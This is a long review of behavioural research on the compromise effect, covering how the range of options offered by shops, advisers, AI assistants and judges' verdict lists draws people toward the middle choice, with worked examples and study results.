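If the compromise effect comes from loss aversion, it shouldn't occur when nobody has anything to lose. Trueblood et al. (2013) tested this by showing 63 students three black rectangles at a time and asking which had the largest area. Height and width took the place of price and quality. In half of the 720 trials, one rectangle was the largest. In the other half, all three had the same area, but one was between the others in height and width. Students got no feedback and no reward for being right.

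Students chose a rectangle 42% of the time when it was in the middle and 40% when it was at the end, after the researchers excluded four students who did badly on the trials with a correct answer. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), and about two thirds of the students showed the effect. Similar experiments with rectangles produced the attraction effect (51% against 46%) and the similarity effect (37% against 32%).

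Trueblood et al. concluded that loss aversion cannot explain the effect in both shopping and perception, because a rectangle's narrowness is not a loss. The sizes of the effects weaken that conclusion. Trueblood et al. list 16 points for Simonson's consumer goods and 14 for those in another study, but only 2 for rectangles. People could have a small general tendency toward the middle and a much larger one that does depend on gains and losses.

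An earlier experiment that Trueblood et al. include in the same comparison is better evidence against loss aversion. Students judged from two eyewitness testimonies which of three suspects was most likely to have committed a crime. They chose a suspect 48% of the time when that suspect was in the middle of the range and 38% when that suspect was at the end, although the students weren't buying anything or giving anything up.

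Supporters of loss aversion can reply that people give extra weight to any shortfall, including a shortfall in height. One computer model of choice, the leaky competing accumulator, gives disadvantages this extra weight. It simulates a person building up impressions of each option, one attribute at a time, until one option reaches a threshold. Trueblood et al. accept that the weighting could describe attention to negative differences instead of feelings about losses, but they see no reason why negative differences should matter more when people judge size. They prefer a rival model, multialternative decision field theory, which produces the effect from the distances between options without giving disadvantages extra weight.

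People may avoid extremes even when they are not choosing among options. Those who consider an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity tend to give an estimate too close to that number, and *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that this happens partly because people are reluctant to make extreme judgments. Estimating a single quantity involves no trade-off between attributes, so the explanation based on loss aversion across attributes does not apply.

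### Where the accounts disagree

If people choose the middle option because it is easier to justify, the compromise effect should grow when others are watching. Loss aversion, concavity, balance and habit give no reason to expect this, so adding an audience is a natural way to test the explanation. So far, a small pilot has produced a clear result, and a larger study that gave only a weak warning about an audience has produced an unclear one. A decisive test would have people actually defend their choices in front of others.

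If ordinary loss aversion fully explained the compromise effect, the effect should disappear when there is nothing to gain or lose. The suspects experiment suggests that it doesn't. The effect was also only 2 points for rectangles but about 15 for consumer goods, which suggests that something else adds to it when people choose for themselves. Decision time may explain part of the difference. Trueblood et al. cite experiments by Pettibone in which the effect grew when people had longer to decide, and students judging hundreds of rectangles decide quickly. More time also gives people more opportunity to look for reasons.

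Of these accounts, only attribute balance predicts that people will prefer a compromise when there are just two options, or when the compromise is at the end of a set of three. Both predictions held in Chernev's experiments, but only when the attributes shared a scale.

Under loss aversion, spreading the options out makes the middle one more attractive, and concavity and fear of criticism imply the same. But someone who takes the middle by habit should do so no matter how far apart the ends are. This difference matters to anyone deciding which options to offer. Suppose an adviser wants clients to take a plan with 40% in shares. If clients are loss averse, offering it between plans with 0% and 80% should draw more of them to it than offering it between plans with 20% and 60%. If they choose the middle by habit, both pairs should work equally well.

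## What do people infer from the range they are offered?

People may take the middle option because they learn something from the range. Shops tend to stock what sells, so the sizes on a shelf are evidence about the people who shop there, and an average customer can reasonably guess that the middle size will fit. Using the set of options as evidence about what is normal, good or suitable for oneself is called *contextual inference*. If this were the only reason people pick the middle, the effect should disappear when the range contains no useful information. Loss aversion, fear of criticism and habit could all still lead someone to the middle of such a range.

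### Knowing your rank but not your size

Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, argued that fully rational buyers could produce the compromise effect. The buyers he describes don't know which product suits them, but they know something about how their tastes compare with other people's. Someone who cares about quality as much as most people do can then choose the middle product, assuming that sellers have matched their products to the range of buyers' tastes.

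Suppose a traveller needs gloves in a country whose sizing she doesn't know, and the shop sells sizes 7, 8 and 9. She knows her hands are about average, so she buys size 8. If the shop sold sizes 8, 9 and 10, the same reasoning would lead her to buy size 9.

Suppose 100 travellers follow this rule, 25 with small hands, 50 with average hands and 25 with large hands. If the shop sells only sizes 7 and 8, the small-handed travellers take size 7, the large-handed ones take size 8, and the average ones cannot tell which size fits and split evenly. If the shop adds size 9, all the average travellers take size 8. Among 100 local people who have the same mix of hands but know their sizes, those who need size 9 take size 8 when the shop doesn't sell it.

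| Glove size | Travellers, two sizes | Travellers, three sizes | Locals, two sizes | Locals, three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 9 | | 25 | | 25 |
| Size 8 relative to size 7 | 50% | 67% | 75% | 67% |

Among the locals, size 9 takes buyers only from size 8, so the relative share of size 8 falls, as the betweenness inequality requires. Among the travellers, its relative share rises, which is a compromise effect. Both groups are rational and have the same hand sizes, and they differ only in whether they know their size. The travellers' 25/50/25 split is not far from the 22/57/21 split among the three Minolta cameras, but the glove figures are only an illustration.

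The same rule could produce polarization. If few people think they care less about quality than others do, few will place themselves at the cheap end of the range, and few will choose the cheapest option when two higher-quality ones are offered.

Wernerfelt's argument, as Kivetz and colleagues describe it, assumes that people are more certain of how their preferences compare with other people's than of what they want from a specific product. It also assumes that they use the options to infer both other people's tastes and the range of products on the market. The first assumption is easier to accept for gloves than for cameras, because people can see each other's hands, but many would struggle to say whether they care more about camera quality than most buyers do. Wernerfelt used several examples to argue that people often follow rules like this one, and he treated the compromise effect as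 only preliminary evidence that they do.

### How much of the effect beliefs can predict

In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer (1997) measured people's beliefs about the market. They ran an experiment with the usual design for context effects and also recorded where people thought the available products lay on a line from low price and low quality to high price and high quality. Economists call this a Hotelling line, after a model in which buyers and products have positions along a line and each buyer prefers the nearest product.

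Researchers can use people's beliefs about where an option sits in the market to predict their choices. For example, people might place a $240 camera near the top of the market when the only alternative is cheaper, but halfway up when a $470 camera is also on offer. Buyers who think of themselves as average should then find the $240 camera more suitable in the second case. Researchers can add up these changes across people to estimate the context effect that inference alone would produce, and compare it with the effect they observe.

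Prelec and colleagues found that, for the products they tested, inference accounted for two-thirds of the average size of the effect and about half of the variation in its size between product categories. This is the best evidence that contextual inference matters, but it shows only that people hold beliefs that would lead them toward the middle. It is less clear that they use those beliefs when choosing, because loss aversion could also move them toward the middle.

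In three controlled experiments and one natural experiment, Bertini and Wathieu found that people were willing to pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when they considered them among many alternatives instead of few. The proposed explanation is that buyers who are unsure how much quality matters take a crowded range as a sign that other people care about small differences in quality. On this account, buyers infer this from the number of options instead of their position, but they are also using the range to learn about other buyers.

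### When sellers know that buyers learn

If buyers learn from the range, a seller has a reason to choose the range with this in mind. In *Contextual Inference in Markets*, Kamenica (2008) used a model where sellers know things that buyers don't to show that the compromise effect can arise in a market equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour given what the other side does. In this equilibrium, a firm may add what Kamenica calls a premium loss leader, an expensive product of excessively high quality that increases demand for the firm's other products.

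Suppose a firm earns $20 on each basic coffee machine and $50 on each better one. If 100 buyers split evenly between them, the firm earns $3,500. The firm then adds a luxury machine, on which it loses $30 per sale. Some buyers conclude that people care more about coffee machines than they had thought, and now 30 buy the basic machine, 65 the better one and 5 the luxury one. The firm earns $600 and $3,250 on the first two and loses $150 on the third, for a total of $3,700. Adding the luxury machine raises the firm's profit by $200, even though the firm loses money on each one it sells.

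Simonson and Tversky describe how Williams-Sonoma, a kitchen goods retailer, sold a bread-baking appliance for $275 and later added a similar but larger one for $429. Few people bought the larger one, but sales of the $275 appliance almost doubled. Simonson and Tversky attribute the increase to the contrast between the two offers, and as far as they knew, the company had not expected it. Buyers could also have inferred that if some people pay $429, $275 is a normal price. The case is only an anecdote, and sales might have risen anyway if home baking was becoming more popular.

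Buyers in Kamenica's equilibrium take the firm's motives into account and still learn something useful from the range. Apffelstaedt and Mechtenberg (2016), in *Competition for Context-Sensitive Consumers*, modelled shoppers who don't anticipate that their preferences will change. In their model, competing retailers use a loss leader to attract people into the store, then design the choice there so that naive shoppers switch to a more profitable product. Either model could produce a shelf with a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive product, so we can't tell from the shelf whether its buyers are learning or being exploited.

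### What happens when there is less to learn

Three of the original experiments gave people information that should have made the range less useful as evidence. The compromise effect appeared in all three.

In his main study, Simonson printed the range of each attribute across all brands on the market, so that students could judge the numbers without relying on the options in front of them. For calculators, the range was 6 to 98 functions and a 0.5% to 15% chance of needing a repair. Students who thought their tastes were average, and so aimed for the middle of each range, would have wanted about 52 functions and a repair risk of nearly 8%. When the choices had 16, 24 and 32 functions, the 32-function calculator was closest on both attributes, but only 29% chose it, while 45% chose the 24-function one.

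Every student saw the same printed range, so the differences between groups can't come from different beliefs about the ends of the market. They could still come from different beliefs about where most products and buyers lie between those ends. A few scientific calculators with 98 functions would greatly widen the range without changing what a typical person buys, so a student might reasonably take the three calculators on the page as a better guide to typical purchases.

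Simonson found that listing an unavailable option shifted people's choices between the available ones. When a page listed only a 12-hour and a 14-hour battery, 57% chose the 12-hour one. That share rose to 66% when the page also listed an unavailable 10-hour battery, and fell to 40% when it listed an unavailable 16-hour one instead. Similarly, 50% of students chose a run-down apartment 6 miles away over a better-kept one 11 miles away, but 66% did when the page also listed an unavailable apartment that was even nearer and shabbier.

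These results show that the effect doesn't depend on anyone switching to the added option. They are weaker evidence against contextual inference, because people can still learn about the market from an option that is out of stock. The printed range covered the ends of the market here too, but students may have guessed at why an option was unavailable. For example, they may have assumed that the 10-hour battery had sold out because other buyers care a lot about avoiding corrosion, which would be a reason to choose the 12-hour battery. Simonson and Tversky got inconsistent results when they added an unavailable option that was clearly better than one of the available options but not the other, and they suggested that people may read unavailability as a sign of either high or low popularity.

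The camera control is the strongest of the three. Everyone had looked through five cameras before choosing, so both groups knew that the $469.99 model existed, but the compromise effect still occurred. This rules out the simplest version of contextual inference, in which people learn only that more expensive cameras exist.

This result leaves two other possibilities open. Simonson and Tversky report that the effect recurred but not how large it was, so looking at all five cameras first might have weakened it without removing it, as we would expect if inference explains only part of the effect. People might also have wondered why the researcher then offered them those three cameras, and inferred that someone like them would normally consider those three. None of the three experiments told people how the researcher had chosen the options. A better test would be to tell them that a computer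 had picked the options at random.

Simonson and Tversky also tested a different context effect, the influence of prices people had seen earlier. Some students first made choices in which extra computer memory cost $4 per kilobyte, and others made choices in which it cost $0.50. All of them then chose between computers for which it cost $2. Of those who had seen the high price, 52% chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen the low price. Simonson and Tversky accept that this could be reasonable, since $2 is a good deal if the usual price is $4.

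Simonson and Tversky then repeated the experiment with gifts that combined cash and coupons for free books or compact disks, and told students that one of them would receive the gift they had chosen. Students gained either $5 or $15 for each coupon they gave up in the early choices, and $10 in the later ones. Of the students who had seen $5 first, 73% later chose the gifts with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen $15. Someone who would accept no less than $10 for a coupon has no obvious reason to change their mind after seeing other exchange rates, but the effect was still 26 points, compared with 34 points for computers. Simonson and Tversky concluded that people draw inferences from context whether or not it gives them a valid basis for doing so. On that view, drawing inferences from context is a useful habit that people also apply where it doesn't help them.

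The experiment in which students judged the areas of rectangles is harder to explain this way. Which rectangle is largest doesn't depend on taste, so the students had no reason to compare their tastes with other people's. But the compromise effect there was only about 2 points, so most of the effect in shopping could still come from inference.

### Does a wider range make people think harder?

Rational buyers could also produce the compromise effect without learning anything about the market. In *Contextual Deliberation and Preference Construction*, Guo (2016) proposed that people who don't yet know which option they prefer can think or gather information before choosing, and that the options on offer affect whether this is worth the effort. He calls this *contextual deliberation*.

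Suppose a buyer doesn't know whether she cares about camera quality a little, somewhat or a lot, and thinks the three are equally likely. The table shows, on a made-up scale, how much each camera would be worth to her in each case after subtracting its price.

| Camera | Cares a little | Cares somewhat | Cares a lot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Middle | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2.7 |
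| Top | 0 | 1 | 7 | 2.7 |

If she doesn't think about how much she cares, she takes the cheap camera, which has the best average, 3 points. Suppose that working out how much she cares takes effort equivalent to losing 1 point. When only the cheap and middle cameras are on offer, knowing her taste would get her 3, 4 or 4 points, an average of 3.7. The gain of 0.7 isn't worth the effort, so she takes the cheap camera. When the top camera is also on offer, she could get 3, 4 or 7, an average of 4.7. The gain is now 1.7, so she thinks it over.

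Adding the top camera gives buyers like her a reason to find out what they want. A third will discover that they care somewhat about quality and take the middle camera, a third will take the cheap one, and a third will take the top one. Among those who choose either the cheap or the middle camera, the middle one's share rises from 0% to 50%.

Guo (2022), in *Testing the Role of Contextual Deliberation in the Compromise Effect*, tested this in five experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In a mediation analysis, differences in how long people took to choose uniquely accounted for about half of the total compromise effect on average. The effect also changed when Guo varied how much people deliberated by limiting their time, having them articulate their preferences or changing the order of the tasks.

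Giving people information about the context did not eliminate the effect. This agrees with the camera experiment and is evidence against the idea that people are only learning about the market. Long response times are a poor way to tell explanations apart, because people looking for a choice they can defend also take longer, as Simonson's think-aloud study found, and people working out where they rank among other buyers might too. This overlap may be why Guo's half and the two-thirds that Prelec and colleagues attributed to inference add up to more than the whole effect, although the two teams also used different products and methods.

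Other evidence on time, however, suggests that deliberation does not generally produce the compromise effect. *Fast then Slow* tracked how people revised their choices over time and found that the attraction effect appeared in the first seconds, then shrank or disappeared as people changed their minds. The paper also reports a significant reverse compromise effect, which grew and then faded. The compromise effect itself did not appear as people kept revising.

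Uncertainty about one's own tastes can also make the middle option attractive in a simpler way. Louviere and Meyer, in *Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices*, argue that some models built only to describe the compromise effect follow from the basic principles of rational choice under risk. For example, people can hedge by choosing the middle. Suppose someone may turn out to care only about quality or only about price. Either extreme could give them a payoff of 2 or 0, but the middle option is sure to give them 1, so they will take it if they dislike risk. Hedging alone explains why the middle option is popular, but not why it becomes more popular when a new extreme joins a pair, because a cautious person would already have chosen it from the pair.

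### When the range is not a fair sample

Wernerfelt's rule works only if the middle of the range is the right option for a person of average taste. Sales help keep a shop's range fair, because a shop that stocks only large gloves will lose its small-handed customers to a competitor. An adviser who writes three plans for one client, or an AI assistant that writes three answers for one user, has no sales record to use in correcting the range.

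A range can be unfair even when sales shape it. *Using Extremeness Aversion to Fight Obesity* (Sharpe, Staelin and Huber, 2008) reports three studies that had the same people choose soft drinks from different sets of sizes. People consumed more when the smallest size was missing or a larger one was added, so a firm's most profitable policy was to drop the smaller sizes and add a larger one. Sharpe and colleagues attribute this to extremeness aversion and insensitivity to price, but a customer who used the range to infer how much to drink would make the same mistake. If a restaurant replaces cups of 12, 16 and 20 ounces with cups of 16, 20 and 24, a person who always orders the middle size gets 25% more to drink.

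Suppose the savings plans that suit an adviser's clients run from 0% to 80% in shares, and clients' tastes are spread evenly over this range. A client of average taste should have 40% in shares. If the adviser offers plans with 0%, 40% and 80%, or with 20%, 40% and 60%, the client takes the middle plan, which suits her. If the adviser offers 40%, 60% and 80%, she takes the 60% plan.

The error depends on how far the adviser has moved each end of the range. Let the full range run from *a* to *b* and the offered range from *a′* to *b′*, and let *q* be the client's rank, from 0 for the most cautious client to 1 for the boldest. A client who matches her rank to the offered range is wrong by

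$$(1-q)(a'-a) + q(b'-b)$$

The adviser raised the bottom of the range by 40 points. For the average client, *q* is 0.5, so the error is half of that, or 20 points.

| Client's rank | Suitable share of savings in shares | Share inferred from the 40–80% range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way up (*q* = 0.25) | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Average (*q* = 0.5) | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Three quarters of the way up (*q* = 0.75) | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

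Removing the cautious end of the range misleads cautious clients the most. With $100,000 in savings, the average client has $20,000 more in shares than suits her. If shares then fell by 30% and her other savings kept their value, she would lose $18,000 instead of $12,000.

An adviser can mislead clients without intending to. Plans with 40%, 60% and 80% in shares might be a fair range for clients in their thirties, but an adviser who offers the same three plans to everyone will mislead older clients who are suited to more cautious plans.

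A client who suspects that the adviser has left out some plans will correct her estimate only partly. Suppose the average client thinks the range is equally likely to be fair, in which case 60% suits her, or to be missing its cautious half, in which case 40% does. Her best estimate is 50%, still 10 points too high. She would reach 40% only if she were certain that the adviser had left out the cautious half, and she can't learn that from the three plans alone.

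## What strengthens or weakens the pull when the options come as advice?

A client whose adviser has left out the cautious plans won't necessarily choose the middle one of the rest. She may know exactly what she wants, be in a hurry, or leave without a plan. Researchers have varied several of these conditions, but mostly with products described on a page and without an adviser, so their results apply to advised clients only by analogy.

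### Caring about both attributes, and knowing little about them

Someone who cares about only one attribute can take the option that is best on it, so the pull toward the middle should be strongest for people who want both attributes and can't decide between them. Levav, Kivetz and Cho (2010), in *Motivational Compatibility and Choice Conflict*, tested this with 200 students. Some wrote down two of their hopes, which tends to make people look for gains, and the others wrote down two of their obligations, which tends to make people look for safety. All then chose from sets of three options in eight categories. The two attributes were either both about gains, such as a laptop's speed and memory, or both about avoiding trouble, such as its weight and warranty.

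The compromise effect was larger in 21 of 32 comparisons when the attributes matched the students' frame of mind (p < 0.005). For camcorders described by weight and battery life, being the middle option raised a camcorder's relative share by 11 points among students who had written about obligations and lowered it by 31 points among those who had written about hopes. For camcorders described by picture quality and zoom, it raised the share by 13 points in the obligations group and 50 points in the hopes group.

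These effect sizes are unreliable. Levav and colleagues divided the students into 12 groups of about 17, and one comparison for phone plans gave a difference of 134 points, which is far too large to be a true effect. The direction of the effect is more believable because it held across most of the comparisons.

When neither attribute matched what students were looking for, they often chose one of the ends, which Levav and colleagues call "pick-your-poison". They argue that two moderate drawbacks feel worse than one large one. They also found that people compromised when both features were good, such as the number of sunny days at a destination, but chose one of the ends when both were bad, such as the number of rainy days. If this carries over to savings, more clients would take the middle of three plans when an adviser describes them by growth and income than when the adviser describes them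 by fees and possible losses.

Lack of knowledge should also strengthen the pull, because people who can't work out what the options are worth have more reason to look for a safe one. *Effect of incomplete information on the compromise effect* makes this argument, and Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, citing Chuang and colleagues, also say that a lack of information strengthens the effect. Wernerfelt's glove example suggests the same, since only the travellers, who don't know their size, use the range to find it. Liu and Trueblood's experiments can't show whether familiarity weakens the effect, because the middle job lost share whether or not people had experience of the work. Clients usually know less about the options than their adviser does, so if ignorance strengthens the pull, it should be strong when the options come as advice.

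### Time pressure

Dhar, Nowlis and Sherman (2000), in *Trying hard or hardly trying*, found that time pressure reduced both the compromise effect and people's preference for an option that was average on everything. This suggests that people take the middle option because they have compared the options closely. If they took it to save effort, hurrying them should make them take it more often. The same explanation was supported by a study using Mouselab, a program that hides each piece of information until the participant moves the cursor over it.

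This fits Simonson's think-aloud study and Guo's experiments with limited time, though *Fast then Slow* suggests that extra time doesn't always produce a compromise effect. Clients are often given a week to think about three plans to protect them from pressure. That may protect them from a hard sell, but Dhar and colleagues' result suggests that it won't protect them from a skewed range and could strengthen the range's influence.

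### Freedom to choose nothing

People can ignore advice, so experiments that force a choice may exaggerate how much a range of options can steer them. Dhar and Simonson found a smaller compromise effect among people who could decline to buy, which is consistent with this.

That finding is now in doubt. In *A Reexamination of the Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, a forthcoming commentary, Evangelidis reports nine large, preregistered replications of Dhar and Simonson's studies. The replications supported only some of the original hypotheses, and letting people choose nothing did not consistently reduce the share of any particular kind of option.

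The idea that people put off choosing when trade-offs are difficult has also lost support. In 2023, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson reported 40 replications of experiments that had found this effect, with 26,703 people in all, and the results cast doubt on the original finding. Levav had earlier co-written the study of hopes and obligations, which also found that people were more inclined to postpone a choice when both attributes mattered to them.

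The freedom to decline could matter in other ways. *Rejectable Choice Sets* argues that merely offering a "none of these" option may change which of the other options people take, even if nobody uses it. But we can no longer safely assume that the compromise effect shrinks when people can say no. These replications don't affect the separate evidence that the effect shrinks when people pay for what they choose.

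### When one option is already the favourite

Most of the classic experiments started with two options that were about equally popular, but an adviser's clients may strongly prefer one plan to another. The effect then depends on which plan is in the middle.

*Preference Construction under Prominence* (Evangelidis, 2015) describes an experiment, carried out with Levav and Simonson, in which 302 online participants chose a Toshiba hard drive. When the choice was between a 500 GB drive for $57.89 and a 750 GB drive for $61.99, 94% took the larger one. Adding a 320 GB drive for $49.98 made the 500 GB drive the middle option, and its share rose from 6% to 21%. Adding a 1 TB drive for $75.60 instead made the 750 GB drive the middle option, but its share fell from 94% to 23%.

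They ran the same test with other products and repeated two of them. The table gives relative shares, which exclude buyers of the added option and are calculated from the raw shares that Evangelidis reports.

| Test | Less popular option, in the pair | Less popular option, in the middle | Favourite, in the pair | Favourite, in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | 6% | 24% | 94% | 61% |
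| Hard drive, repeated | 8% | 20% | 92% | 69% |
| Camera | 5% | 24% | 95% | 73% |
| Film on Blu-ray | 30% | 44% | 70% | 60% |
| Music player | 7% | 21% | 93% | 52% |
| Television | 14% | 31% | 86% | 64% |
| Car, added option close by | 19% | 34% | 81% | 84% |
| Car, added option further away | 19% | 47% | 81% | 82% |

The less popular option gained 12 to 28 points in every test. The favourite's relative share fell in six of the eight tests and barely changed in the two with cars.

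Evangelidis argues that people choosing between two options go by the attribute they care about most, which was capacity for 83% of people asked about hard drives. Adding an option beyond the less popular one makes the less popular one the compromise, which gives people a new reason to choose it. Adding an option beyond the favourite takes away the favourite's main selling point, since the 750 GB drive no longer has the most capacity.

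The favourite's losses could have more ordinary explanations. An option with 94% of the choices has almost no room to gain, and people who want capacity may prefer the 1 TB drive. These explanations don't fully account for the hard drive results, because the 500 GB drive also rose from 6% to 15% when the larger one was added, although it was still at the bottom of the range. But the gains of the less popular options are better evidence of a compromise effect than the favourites' losses are of the opposite effect.

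In the repeated tests, 300 people also rated how important each attribute was. Their ratings didn't depend on which drives or cars they had seen, so the added option doesn't seem to have worked by teaching them which attribute to care about. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2018) conclude in *The Asymmetric Impact of Context on Advantaged versus Disadvantaged Options* that context effects are more common when the added option is next to the less popular of the original two.

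An adviser can therefore use range framing more effectively to sell a plan that few clients want than one that most already prefer. Suppose 90 of 100 clients would choose a cautious plan over a moderate one. Adding a bold plan could lead a dozen more clients to choose the moderate plan, if people choose savings plans the way they choose hard drives. Adding an even more cautious plan would probably not lead more clients to choose the cautious one.

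### Choosing for someone else, or with them

Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, again citing Chuang and colleagues, also list deciding for others among the conditions that strengthen the effect. This follows from Simonson's account of the middle as the safest choice. Suppose someone is picking a savings plan for a person whose tastes she doesn't know, and the plans range from 0% to 80% in shares. She can be wrong by 80 points if she picks an end, but by no more than 40 if she picks the middle. An adviser recommending a plan to a client is in the same position, so advisers may favour the middle themselves, even without meaning to steer anyone.

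Pairs of people may also choose differently from individuals. Boldt and Arora (2017), in *Dyadic Compromise Effect*, studied students and then married couples making retirement investment choices, using a statistical model that allowed for a compromise effect in the joint decision. According to Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, the effect is stronger in pairs than in individuals. This could come from bargaining, even if neither person is drawn to the middle. It matters for advice because couples often see an adviser together.

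### High stakes

Real payment is different from high stakes. A person who buys a pen in an experiment spends real money but risks very little, while a person who imagines choosing a pension faces a large decision but spends nothing. Experiments with real payment bear on whether people take the choice seriously, but they don't by themselves show how people make choices that could change their lives. High stakes might weaken the pull by making people work out what they want, or strengthen it by making them more afraid of a mistake.

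Decisions about financial risk can show the compromise effect. *Controlling for Compromise Effects Debiases Estimates of Preference Parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 550 people that used a common method of measuring attitudes to risk. Participants go down a list of choices between lotteries, and the point at which they switch between the two kinds shows how much risk they accept. When the researchers changed which choices were in the middle of the list, the estimates of people's attitudes to risk changed too.

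Suppose a client compares a 50% chance of $100 with a series of sure amounts. If the list runs from $10 to $50 and she switches near the middle, the gamble appears to be worth about $30 to her. If the list runs from $30 to $70, it appears to be worth about $50, and she seems much more willing to take risks. An adviser who uses such a list to decide which plans to show could therefore misjudge her tolerance for risk before offering her any options.

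### When the range comes from an adviser

The pull toward the middle should be stronger when a client believes her adviser chose the options for her than when a shop stocks a range for all its customers. In Wernerfelt's account, only a buyer of average taste should take the middle of a shop's range, and a cautious buyer should look lower down. But a client who believes her adviser built three plans around her needs has reason to think the middle one is the adviser's best guess, whatever her tastes are. The pull should therefore affect cautious and bold clients alike.

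An investor a quarter of the way up the scale from most cautious to boldest might need 20% of her savings in shares but be offered plans with 40%, 60% and 80%. If she assumes the range is meant for all customers, as in a shop, she places herself a quarter of the way up it and infers that 50% suits her. If she thinks an adviser tailored the range to her, she infers that the middle option, 60%, suits her, and her error grows from 30 points to 40. This is a theoretical prediction, not an experimental result. A researcher could test it by telling some people that an expert had picked the options for them and others that the same options were the standard ones.

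When an adviser marks one plan as recommended, the client no longer has to guess which plan the adviser thinks suitable, so the part of the compromise effect that comes from contextual inference should shrink. Fear of criticism should also matter less, because she can point to the recommendation if the plan does badly. Loss aversion should still push her toward the middle plan, since the recommendation doesn't change the plans' drawbacks.

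A recommendation can strengthen or weaken the pull toward the middle, depending on which option the adviser recommends. In Simonson's calculator study, being in the middle multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 1.9. Suppose, for illustration, that a recommendation doubles the odds and that the two effects multiply. If clients would otherwise split evenly between two plans, 66% would choose the middle one, and 79% would choose it if the adviser also recommended it. If the adviser recommended the other plan, about 49% would choose the middle one. On these numbers, an honest recommendation of an end plan could cancel the pull toward the middle.

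When a menu recommends its middle plan, an experimenter can't tell whether people choose that plan because of the recommendation or because of its position. The experimenter would have to vary the two separately, for instance by changing the other options so that the 60% plan is in the middle for some people and at the end for others, with and without a recommendation. If the plan's position made no difference once it was recommended, that would favour contextual inference over loss aversion.

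Distrust should also weaken the inference clients draw from the range, though it needn't remove the pull. Prelec and colleagues estimated that inference accounts for about two-thirds of the effect for the products they tested. If that held for advice, a shift of 15 points would shrink to about 5 for a client who inferred nothing from the range. A client who suspects that the adviser added the bold plan just to sell the moderate one has a reason to avoid the moderate one, and might move away from the middle. She would have to suspect the range in particular, because someone who distrusts an adviser's motives in general may still assume that the plans offered are the normal ones.

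### An AI model as the adviser

Chang (2025), in *Impact of LLM Introversion and Extraversion on User Choice Closure*, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to converse in either an introverted or an extroverted style. The 32 participants used the models to divide money among investment funds and to choose insurance for studying abroad. The extroverted model made people more willing to try high-risk investments, while the introverted one consistently guided them toward moderate-risk options.

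Chang's results suggest that an AI adviser's manner can move people toward the middle or away from it. Chang varied how the model spoke but kept the options the same, so the results aren't evidence of a compromise effect. People may have chosen moderate risk because the introverted model argued for it or sounded more careful. The study had 32 participants and tested how agreeableness, extraversion, technological insecurity and risk tolerance changed the results, so some of the differences could easily be due to chance.

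An experiment on range framing would change the options the model listed while keeping its manner fixed. The inference account leaves open whether people would see the range as tailored to them, as neutral because a machine produced it, or as suspect. Their view could differ between a general chatbot and one run by a fund company.

The table separates conditions that researchers have tested on ranges of options from those supported by an argument about advice. "Stronger" means a stronger pull toward the middle.

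| Condition | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser cares about both attributes | Stronger | Moderate for the direction, weak for the size: 21 of 32 comparisons, in very small groups |
| Chooser lacks information | Stronger | Limited: fits theory, and Rosendo-Rios and Shukla report it from earlier work |
| Time pressure | Weaker | Moderate: Dhar and colleagues, with some support from Guo |
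| Freedom to choose nothing | Unclear | Nine large replications cast doubt on the earlier finding that it weakens the pull |
| Middle option was the less popular of the pair | Stronger | Good: gains in all eight tests |
| Middle option was already the favourite | None, or reversed | Good for the lack of a gain, though the favourites had little room to rise |
| Choosing for someone else | Stronger | Limited: Rosendo-Rios and Shukla report it from earlier work |
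| Choosing as a pair | Stronger | Limited: may reflect bargaining |
| High stakes | Unknown | Real payment tends to weaken the effect, but that is a different condition |
| Options tailored by an adviser | Probably stronger | Argument only |
| Adviser recommends the middle option | More people choose it, though position may matter less | Argument only |
| Adviser recommends an end option | Weaker | Argument only |
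| Chooser distrusts the range | Weaker, possibly reversed | Argument only |
| AI adviser with a reserved manner | More choices of moderate risk | Very weak: 32 people, and no change in the range |

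## Do the available verdicts change what jurors decide?

Jurors, like an adviser's clients, choose from a list that someone else has drawn up. In a homicide trial, the possible verdicts range from not guilty through manslaughter to murder, and the judge may leave some of them out. If people avoid the ends of a range, the list could affect whether the defendant goes to prison, and for how long.

In the United States, milder verdicts usually reach the jury as *lesser included offences*. Craig (1983), in *Improving Jury Deliberations*, defines these as offences whose elements are all part of the crime charged, or that a person must commit in order to commit that crime. Murder includes manslaughter and negligent homicide, and robbery includes larceny. The prosecution or the defence usually has to ask for the milder option, and the judge can allow it only if the evidence could support a conviction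 for it. Craig traces the practice to prosecutors who had brought too serious a charge or couldn't prove part of it. Defendants later began asking for it too, because it gave juries a way to show mercy.

### The Algiers Motel trial

During the Detroit riots of July 1967, police officers, state troopers and National Guardsmen rushed into the annex of the Algiers Motel after a report of sniping. They found no guns, but three Black men were dead by the time the police left. Kaplan and Simon (1972), in *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim*, describe the trial of Ronald August, the white patrolman who shot one of them, 19-year-old Auburey Pollard. The judge, William Beer, let the jury choose only between acquittal and first-degree murder, although he could have added second-degree murder and manslaughter. Both the prosecution and the defence objected. The jury acquitted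 August in February 1970, and many lawyers blamed the lack of intermediate verdicts.

The psychologist Neil Vidmar tested this idea the same year, by giving mock jurors a similar shooting case with different lists of verdicts. Kaplan and Simon report these results:

| Verdict | Two verdicts on the list | Four verdicts on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Not guilty | 54% | 8% |
| Manslaughter or second-degree murder | | 84% |
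| First-degree murder | 46% | 8% |

Acquittals also became more common as the mildest guilty verdict on the list became more severe. Kaplan and Simon conclude that a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible should make sure the jury can choose the middle verdicts, while one who wants convictions for first-degree murder should try to keep those verdicts off the list.

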